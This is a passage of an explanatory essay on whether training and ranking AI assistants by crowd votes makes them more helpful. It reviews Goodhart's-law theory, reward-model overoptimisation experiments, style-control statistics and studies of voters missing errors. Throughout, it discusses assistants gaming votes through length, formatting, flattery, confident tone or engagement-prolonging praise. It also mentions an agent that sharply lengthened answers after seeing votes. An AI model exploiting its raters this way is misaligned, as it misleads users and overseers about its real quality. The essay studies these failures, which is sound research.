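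For an assistant, an omitted item might be whether a medical answer is correct in ways that no voter checks. The theorems apply only if this correctness trades off against what voters notice. Sometimes it does, as when a careful answer needs qualifications that make it longer and less confident. But a model that knows more medicine may well write answers that are both clearer and more accurate, in which case the theorems don't apply.

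Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can keep gaining if she regularly rewrites the instructions to name whatever matters most at the time, provided the machine wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. Arena's style control and factuality ranking look like such revisions. But the proof assumes that the person knows which neglected item has become the most valuable, and a lab can still aim for the unrevised ranking.

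Even a small flaw in a score can keep an agent from pursuing its goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a big reward for reaching its goal but must then wait a long time before it can earn another. If the score also gives a small reward for staying at a step along the way, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. A vote on one answer doesn't create this incentive, but a rating after every turn of a conversation might. An assistant could collect more approval by making a student feel she is making progress than by solving her problem so she can leave.

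### Rare tricks and thick tails

Even when nothing is missing and the error is unrelated to helpfulness, the mild result can fail, because it depends on bell curves. Suppose the vote score equals helpfulness, except that one answer in a thousand happens to contain a trick that adds ten units to the score and nothing for the user. Votes and helpfulness then have a correlation of 0.95 across all answers. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers will rarely meet the trick, and gains about 1.7 units of helpfulness. With 100 answers she gains about 2.3. With 2,000 she will probably choose an answer with the trick, and her expected gain falls to about 0.9.

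A still larger search would improve matters again, since she could pick the most helpful of many answers that use the trick. That works only if there is no bigger trick to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when there always is one. They call an error heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

which means that huge errors are rare, but not exponentially rare. Bell curves are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of helpfulness, and helpfulness has no upper limit, stronger optimisation raises helpfulness without limit. If the error has a tail sufficiently heavier than that of helpfulness, selecting for ever higher scores leaves helpfulness at its starting average. The developer gets an enormous score for an assistant no better than the one she began with.

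The usual safeguard doesn't prevent this. Developers who train against a reward model generally limit how far the assistant may drift from its original behaviour, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. But an assistant could exploit the reward model to get enormous scores on a tiny share of its answers. That could raise its average score without limit while hardly changing its overall behaviour.

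Kwa and colleagues then tested a small and a medium-sized reward model on tens of thousands of strings of text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous, and a program that searched for very high-scoring strings found only modest scores. These results are somewhat reassuring for a developer who trains on votes, but they don't show that the errors are independent of helpfulness, and the researchers think the errors probably aren't.

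They give an example of how much this matters. Let voters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large, unbiased errors on those within one unit of average. Nearly all of the highest-scoring answers will then be middling ones that benefited from an error, so the helpfulness of the winners gets stuck. (The paper puts the limit at the average itself. With the numbers it uses, the limit is actually one unit above average, but progress stops either way.)

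*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when raising the score has stopped helping, and strong when it has begun to do harm. For thick-tailed errors, the paper's rule of thumb is to keep at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) fraction of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. Even a correlation of 0.9 allows a developer to discard only about half of them. To pick the best of 16, or the top 6%, she would need a correlation of about 0.998. The rule is cautious. In the example with the trick, it would limit her to the top third, although she could safely have picked the best of 100.

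*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form of the law, in which the score becomes useless for telling the top candidates apart but their helpfulness keeps rising, as in the earlier example with 16 versions. The paper shows that when helpfulness and error follow bell curves, the law stays benign even if the two are related, as long as helpfulness varies more than the error does. If instead the error has four times the variance of helpfulness and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra unit of score lowers helpfulness by a quarter of a unit on average. But votes and helpfulness would then be negatively correlated from the start, so anyone who measured both would notice. With bell curves, therefore, the ordinary correlation between votes and helpfulness is a safe guide to whether votes make a good target.

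Outside those conditions, a rising vote share can be badly misleading. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which scores can err most for the least helpful options, and helpfulness sinks to its minimum as the score rises. An assistant would fit this case if it were most charming when it had nothing useful to say. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the strong form of Goodhart's law in a simple simulation of a recommendation system whose suggestions changed what its user liked. If people can get used to an assistant's praise, votes they cast before using it won't reveal that change.

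How skilfully a system optimises also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will do far worse than one that acts at random. This holds even if its designers learned the objective from people's choices. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good results. These results apply more naturally to an agent that runs a company's software for months than to a chatbot whose answer a voter reads and judges directly.

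### What experiments with reward models found

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimise an assistant against a reward model before the reward model stops being useful. Human votes would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the public. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised an assistant against a small model while tracking the large model's score.

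The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's typically rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised assistant and the original, the gain *R* in the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd) when they picked the best of *n* answers

R = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant itself

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly errors reduce them. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they extended the search to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty for drifting from the original assistant had the same effect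 as stopping early. Simple regressional failure can't make the true score fall, so the researchers attributed most of the decline to the extremal form.

The models in that experiment are out of date, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites 2024 work that found the same rise and fall when developers train an assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also cites studies that reduced the problem by combining several reward models or by scoring answers cautiously where the reward models' scores were uncertain. Kwa and colleagues tried to explain why Gao's curves fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. Their best guess is that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones.

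Aouad and colleagues asked how the number of votes limits the gain. In a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Extra optimisation pays until *K* reaches about the logarithm of the number of votes. Beyond that, only more votes raise the ceiling, and they do so very slowly. Going from 600 votes to 300,000 raises it by about 40%, and if the law held that far, going on to Arena's 82 million would add only another 20%.

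They tested this on prompts from Arena, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the voters. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain with error-free votes, and about 95% when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the votes. With noisy votes and the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence that the gain grows slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square root in the formula.

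All of these experiments measure how well one model predicts another that stands in for a voter. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments don't measure the gap between the answers people choose and what they want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Collecting new votes helps with only one of these gaps, the one between the reward model and the voters. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on new votes *r* times raises the final score by βd log r. Arena collects votes on each new model, so labs that use it are well placed to do this. But if voters themselves prefer a hand that only appears to be holding the ball, asking them again will produce the same mistake.

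### Who would be right, and when

Defenders of crowd voting would be right if winning answers beat losing ones mostly because of qualities users would still want after checking the answers. Voters could overrate tone and formatting somewhat, as long as these had real value or took little away from content. Their other errors would have to be scattered, with no rare tricks that win by a wide margin, and developers would have to keep collecting votes on their newest models' answers. Under these conditions, a lab that optimized for votes would make its answers more helpful, though by less than its vote share suggested.

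Critics of crowd preference would be right in any of three cases: appeal competes with content and voters value appeal at more than about twice its worth; votes miss something that takes effort to provide, such as accuracy on questions voters can't check; or bad answers leave the most room for charm. In the first two cases, votes and helpfulness could rise together for years while assistants fell further short of how helpful they could have been.

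Both sides could be right about the same votes. In the example with the trick, picking the best of 100 answers works well and picking the best of 2,000 works badly, even though the voters and answers are the same. Training applies far more optimisation pressure than ranking does, so the leaderboard could rank assistants well even if training on its votes makes them worse.

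## Do votes reward presentation over content?

How much harm a developer does by optimizing for votes depends partly on how heavily voters weigh presentation. In the earlier example about effort, voters could overrate presentation by a factor of about two before the developer would do better to ignore it. Researchers have tried to measure how much presentation counts in real votes, mostly by comparing winning answers with losing ones. A few have rewritten an answer in a different style and asked people to choose between the versions.

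### How style control works

Arena's method dates from August 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sought to explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested.

For every vote, the team counted four things in both answers: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, list items and pieces of bold text. They turned each pair of counts into a relative difference:

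(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The team then rescaled each measure to a standard deviation of 1 and added all four to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + g₁ × length difference + g₂ × list difference + ...

A computer fits the strengths and the weights (the *g*s) to the votes at the same time, using the same method as for ordinary scores. The adjusted scores are the strengths converted to the usual 400-point scale.

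The calculation can separate the effect of length from ability because the same model writes both long and short answers. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answer is the longer one, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). That weight is worth about 43 Arena points. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points, so it wins 64% of votes, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. If the answers were equally long, A would lead by 57 points and would be expected to win 58% of votes.

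These weights depend on which other features the calculation includes. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111 and the weight on bold to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so the formatting weights then included some of the effect of length.

### What moved on Arena

When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while a version of GPT-4o stayed first. Claude 3 Opus would have risen to 8th with a control for formatting alone, and to 14th with a control for length alone. An adjusted rank therefore depends on which features the analyst counts as style.

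In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Google model to grade the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

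The 64% is a raw win rate, so it includes any difference in ability between models that tend to be cheerful and models that don't. The effect of tone alone may be smaller.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena applied the same technique to votes from a new kind of contest, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each bias. Hardly anyone would object to these corrections, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. Correcting for length is harder to justify, since a longer answer may contain something the user needed.

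### What won 137,000 French votes

The largest study of style in 2026 used votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the site in *compar:IA* as designed for people with no technical knowledge and widely used in schools and universities. Visitors need no account and receive no pay. They are self-selected, but they are probably closer to the general public than Arena's enthusiasts are.

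Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed what each voter could see when voting. They then added presentation features in stages to the Bradley-Terry model, which ranked 116 AI models. The table shows how the odds of winning change with each extra standard deviation of a feature.

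| Feature | Formatting feature on its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. Between two equally strong models, an 11% rise in the odds increases a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%, and a 16.8% rise increases it to 53.9%. The estimates for formatting shrink from left to right because the effect is divided among features that usually appear together. In the last column, the estimate for lists could be due to chance.

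Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, so it hardly depends on the answer's length. The association held when Zilinskas and colleagues used another measure of variety, removed common function words or left out capitalised words, though it fell to between 11.7% and 13.3%. This association, the strongest "style" effect in the study, may reflect content rather than presentation. An answer about tenancy that names the relevant law, the deadline and the office to write to will use a wider range of words than one that repeats general advice. The researchers accept that their measure may partly reflect such specific terms.

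Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This drop is the gradual kind of extremal failure described in the previous section.

Voters rewarded markup in some kinds of task but not others. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in requests for code, but 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. Bold text had a positive association in eight of nine kinds of task, all except translation, where emphasis has no obvious purpose. The researchers sorted the tasks with a rough keyword method, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern resembles Caoui's finding that voters' preference for tables varies by task.

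Bold text also had a weaker association with winning in longer conversations. Controlling for the other features, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one turn, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text guides voters when they have little else to judge by. After a few turns, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections.

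That explanation would support the critics of quick votes, but users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder problems or more patience. About 89% of the votes came after a single turn, so the ranking depends mostly on single-turn votes, where bold text had the stronger association.

Small effects on single votes still rearranged the ranking. Controlling for all the measured factors moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A model that formats heavily does so in most of its answers, so a small advantage in each vote adds up in its score. When many models have similar scores, a few points can move a model many places. The adjusted scores still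 had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones.

### Does adjustment find the more capable models?

If presentation only misled voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to tests that don't score presentation. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this using seven benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and three versions of the French ranking.

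| Benchmark | Models compared | Original ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
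| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and controlling for everything lowered it with six. Each change is small enough to be chance, and the seven results aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows. The comparison with the Epoch index, the broadest of the seven, also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on the public leaderboard. Adjustment might still help, but this test provides no evidence that it does.

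This result has two possible explanations. Models that do well on benchmarks may also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes points they earned. Or the companies that can afford to build the most capable models may also spend the most on making answers attractive, in which case presentation would correlate with capability without improving the answers.

A much smaller comparison from October 2026 gave a similar result. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents, each running on a different company's model, had six days to turn the same unfinished language model into an assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants in blind votes. Huang and colleagues rated the assistants using 795 of these votes. The ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with progress on benchmarks, or 0.72 with style control. With only ten assistants, a correlation below about 0.65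 could easily be chance.

An assistant's typical answer length predicted its rating about as well as the benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.78. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% of them when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Some of those votes were probably sensible. The lowest-rated assistant gave very short replies, with 21% of them under 150 characters, or about 25 words. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten with voters, who noticed a problem that its score didn't reflect. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of space and gave people a short or forced answer.

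The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose assistant had ranked last, increased the assistant's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Even after adjustment for length and formatting, the assistant gained 172 points relative to a fixed reference model, but its benchmark progress rose by only four percentage points. Either the longer answers were better in ways the benchmarks didn't test, or the adjustment was too weak for such a large change in length.

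Results from the other assistants suggest that votes depend on more than length, although one agent concluded that length was "the only lever". GPT-6 Astra's assistant cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

### Why the votes can't settle it

Two groups of voters could favour longer answers for different reasons. Voters in the first group might assume that someone put more effort into a long answer. Those in the second might read carefully and choose the answer that covers everything they asked about, which is usually the longer one. If both groups chose the longer answer 60% of the time, an analyst with only the votes and word counts would calculate the same weight for length. Style control would correct a mistake in the first group but penalise models for giving complete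 answers in the second.

Comparing a model with itself doesn't solve the problem. One of its answers may be longer than usual because it contains more content. LMSYS gave the example of a worked solution to a reasoning problem, which makes an answer longer and can also make it more likely to be right.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, came closer to isolating the effect of length, using ratings that 1,396 paid participants gave in late 2023. Each participant rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 100. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93. Later in the conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which ruled out differences between models as an explanation. Extra length was still associated with higher ratings,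 but by only 1.84 points. Even this smaller difference may partly reflect quality, because a model can write a better answer on one attempt than on another.

Chen and colleagues searched these people's written comments and found that 24% had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. This suggests that the preference for length was partly deliberate. It may also have been reasonable at the time, since the median answer was only 57 words.

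Participants also thought longer answers were more factual and informative. Longer answers may give that impression because they contain more facts, or merely because they look thorough.

### Experiments that change the style

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling on arenas to run controlled experiments in September 2026. Other researchers have run smaller experiments.

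*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to exaggerate a single feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three paid participants judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the result.

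People chose the version with more structure, such as lists, about 90% of the time. They chose the lengthened version 33.7% of the time and the version with added jargon 20.9% of the time. Ties and split votes on some pairs leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

The length result suggests that arena voters mostly want what usually comes with a longer answer, rather than length itself. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which mainly adds padding, and people disliked it. Style control for length therefore probably removes some real quality along with any bias.

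The results for jargon are an even clearer reason not to infer causes from votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from a public training set, where people had chosen between ordinary answers. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Answers that use technical terms may often come from models that know the subject, so jargon can be associated with winning even if readers would prefer answers without it. The rewritten answers were also more extreme than most real ones, so their clumsiness could account for part of the gap.

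Structure, however, wins many votes by itself. If every pair were alike, winning the majority in nine out of ten groups of three voters would mean that the structured version got about 80% of individual votes. Under Arena's formula, that share equals a lead of about 240 points, so a plain paragraph would need much better content to beat a neat list.

Lists probably help readers to some extent, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a serious bias. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signposts improved learning on average. The rewriting experiment didn't measure whether people understood or used the structured answers better, so its results don't show whether an 80% preference is too strong. Its participants also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than people voting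 on a website.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive generated answers were. People preferred the assertive ones, and the tone also affected which errors they marked. A confident tone that hides mistakes harms readers, but it might win as many votes as a heading that helps them find what they need.

People can also ignore some superficial additions to an answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students in computer science compared answers with versions that had added markers, such as an appeal to authority or to popular opinion. They rated the two versions nearly equal in quality, while an AI judge scored the marked versions about 0.6 to 1.6 points lower. The students were rating quality against set criteria, so ordinary voters might be easier to sway.

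A reward model trained on votes may also learn to reward features that only happened to accompany good answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to four reward models trained on public preference data. On average, the models scored the lengthened version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For the jargon version, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The researchers then trained the models further on examples in which a rejected answer had been made longer, vaguer or more full of jargon. After that, the models favored the lengthened version 45.2% of the time and the jargon version just over 23% of the time, and their scores on a standard test of reward models barely fell.

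## Can voters tell when an answer is wrong?

A preference for neat lists does little harm if voters still notice when a list is wrong. It is harder to measure whether they notice than which style they like, because somebody has to establish which answer was right. So researchers have often asked experts to judge the same pairs of answers, then counted how often the experts and the voters agree.

### Voters compared with experts

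Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, made the best-known comparison of voters with experts in their 2024 paper. They took 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They hid the models' names and asked Berkeley graduate students to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per contest. Voters agreed with these experts 73 to 83% of the time. The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality and attributed most of the disagreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

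Those rates are less impressive because the contests were lopsided. GPT-4 Turbo won about 80% of them with voters and 83 to 89% with experts. Two people who each pick the same model that often will agree on most contests even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The last column below shows how much agreement the win rates alone would produce, counting every judgement as a win for one side.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Agreement from win rates alone |
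|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

The voters clearly recognised the better model, but there is much less evidence that they could tell which of its answers were bad. Even the experts barely beat the last column in one of the two pairings. By Arena's formula, the voters' choices put GPT-4 Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama 2, while the experts' choices put it 330 to 370 points ahead. Scattered mistakes by voters would shrink the lead in this way, just as random clicks do.

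A later study, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used more evenly matched models. It collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on Search Arena, a section of the site for chatbots that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the contests. Excluding ties, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower.

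Experts make mistakes too, so the 32% disagreement doesn't measure how often voters were wrong. If voters and experts each independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of contests and disagree on the other 32%. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what she wanted from it, so an expert can disagree with her vote without either being wrong.

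### Links that few people open

It seems sensible to favour answers with links, because readers can use them to check claims. Miroyan and colleagues added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had done with length, and found a weight of 0.209. If two models were equally strong, an extra standard deviation of citations would raise one model's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

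A language model then checked whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

Answers that make many claims tend to have more links, both relevant and irrelevant, so voters' apparent preference for irrelevant links may partly be a preference for answers that cover more ground. An experiment can rule this out by adding links at random. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The researchers attached zero, one or five links to the answers, and gave some participants links taken from other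 people's questions.

People trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. Participants hovered over a link, which showed its address, in only 9.8% of the answers that had links. Those who did trusted the answer less, perhaps because they saw a bad link or because they were already suspicious.

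### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, the harshest critic of voters, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan could overflow the round one. The losing answer got the difference right. Surge argues that voters skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks most impressive.

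The cake-pan vote rewarded a false answer, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge hasn't published how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties, and it gives no timing data to support its two-second figure. A reviewer choosing between two answers would disagree with random votes half the time, so 52% disagreement seems to imply that votes contain no information about quality. That conflicts with the 68% agreement in Search Arena and with Jung and colleagues' finding that voters picked the right answer 74% of the time on mathematics prompts. The difference could arise if Surge counted ties as disagreements or chose votes that already looked doubtful.

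Surge also has a commercial interest in the result. In 2026 it launched Antidote, a rival leaderboard that uses expert raters, and public benchmarks help it sell research, data or evaluation products, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. Readers therefore have good reason to want to see the method before relying on the percentage, though Surge's commercial interest doesn't make its examples false.

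### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Controlled studies give better evidence of why people miss errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident in answers that included "I am not sure" than in those that included "I am somewhat sure".

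*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in a different task, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Reading the model's explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but increased their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

People can find a wrong answer more believable than a right one, even when it comes with no explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. When participants saw only a model's answer, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% if it was wrong. They also spent slightly less time on the wrong answers. These questions are harder than most, but the results show what can happen when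 a mistake matches what many people would have guessed.

An assertive tone also makes errors harder to spot. In the experiment on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors. The paid workers had missed errors in general, and had missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the model's ordinary tone, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels aren't an independent check.

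Part of the problem seems to be that people let a general impression decide how they rate the details. The same workers sometimes saw an answer to a different question. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although being off topic doesn't make a claim false. In the summary ratings analysed for *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the crowd's most common mark was 4 for every quality, while the experts' most common mark varied by quality.

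### Three causes of a wrong vote

Voters may choose a wrong answer because they are careless, because they can't check it, or because they knowingly prefer something other than accuracy. One voter clicks without reading. Another reads every word but can't check what the answer says about the size of a 9-inch pan. A third notices that a draft speech has the wrong date but picks it because it is funnier and she can fix the date herself. These votes affect the rankings in different ways.

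Careless votes do little harm if people click at random, as with the greetings that Jung and colleagues found. If one vote in ten is a coin toss, a model that would have won 64% of its contests wins 62.6%, and its rating lead falls from 100 points to about 90. As votes accumulate, the random variation averages out and the better model still comes first.

It can take a lot of votes to average out random ones. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 public Arena votes with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. When they replaced 10%, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third stayed where it was. All three had appeared in relatively few contests, which made their rankings easier to disturb. Replacing 10% with votes that always backed one chosen model raised each of the three by at least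 four places when it was the one chosen. Collecting more votes would reduce the effect of the random votes, but not of the biased ones if their share of the total stayed the same.

Nobody knows how many real voters are careless. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found some evidence that carelessness wasn't growing, at least up to August 2024. The study used 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. If voters had been paying less attention, the stronger model's share of wins would have moved towards one half. During 2024 that share stayed flat, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by almost two percentage points a month. People seem to have become harder to please without getting worse at picking the stronger model.

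Skimming doesn't always produce random votes, though. Hurried voters may all prefer answers with bold headings, and careful voters who can't check the answers may all trust the one that sounds more confident. Errors that voters share in this way don't cancel out.

Suppose model A is right and model B is wrong on 600 prompts, and the reverse is true on another 400. If voters pick the right answer 74% of the time, whichever model gave it, A wins 444 of the contests where it was right and 104 of those where it was wrong. That gives A 548 of the 1,000 contests, so the vote favors the model that was right more often.

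If B's answers sounded more confident, voters might pick A only 60% of the time when A is right, but pick B 95% of the time when B is right. A would then win 360 contests where it was right and 20 where it was wrong. Voters would still pick the right answer in 740 of the 1,000 contests, as before, but B, the less accurate model, would win 620 to 380. More votes would only make its lead more certain. An overall accuracy rate such as Jung and colleagues' 74% therefore can't establish that votes will rank models by accuracy. Researchers also need to know whether voters miss some models' errors more than others'.

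Developers can also train a model to take advantage of errors that voters share, which they can't do with random votes. They can train it to sound sure or to agree with what users already believe, and this may make its errors harder to spot.

A considered preference accumulates in the same way, because many people may want the funnier speech. But it isn't an error, and defenders of the vote say a ranking should reflect it. Votes on data analysis show how hard it is to tell such preferences from errors. In *DSArena*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), people submit their own data and choose between two full reports by AI agents. In 37 of 500 sampled contests, three AI judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 contests (40.5%), while the individual AI judges chose it 68 to 78% of the time.

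The sample is too small to show that users did worse than a coin toss, and the AI judges also decided which report was correct. But these users had a stake in the analysis, and people who gave reasons for their votes on the site cited accuracy 48.5% of the time. Many of them presumably wanted the correct report and took good charts as a sign of accuracy. One contest depended on whether the analysis had treated a lack of evidence for a difference as proof that there was none, an error few people without statistical training would notice.

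### Would experts or more time help?

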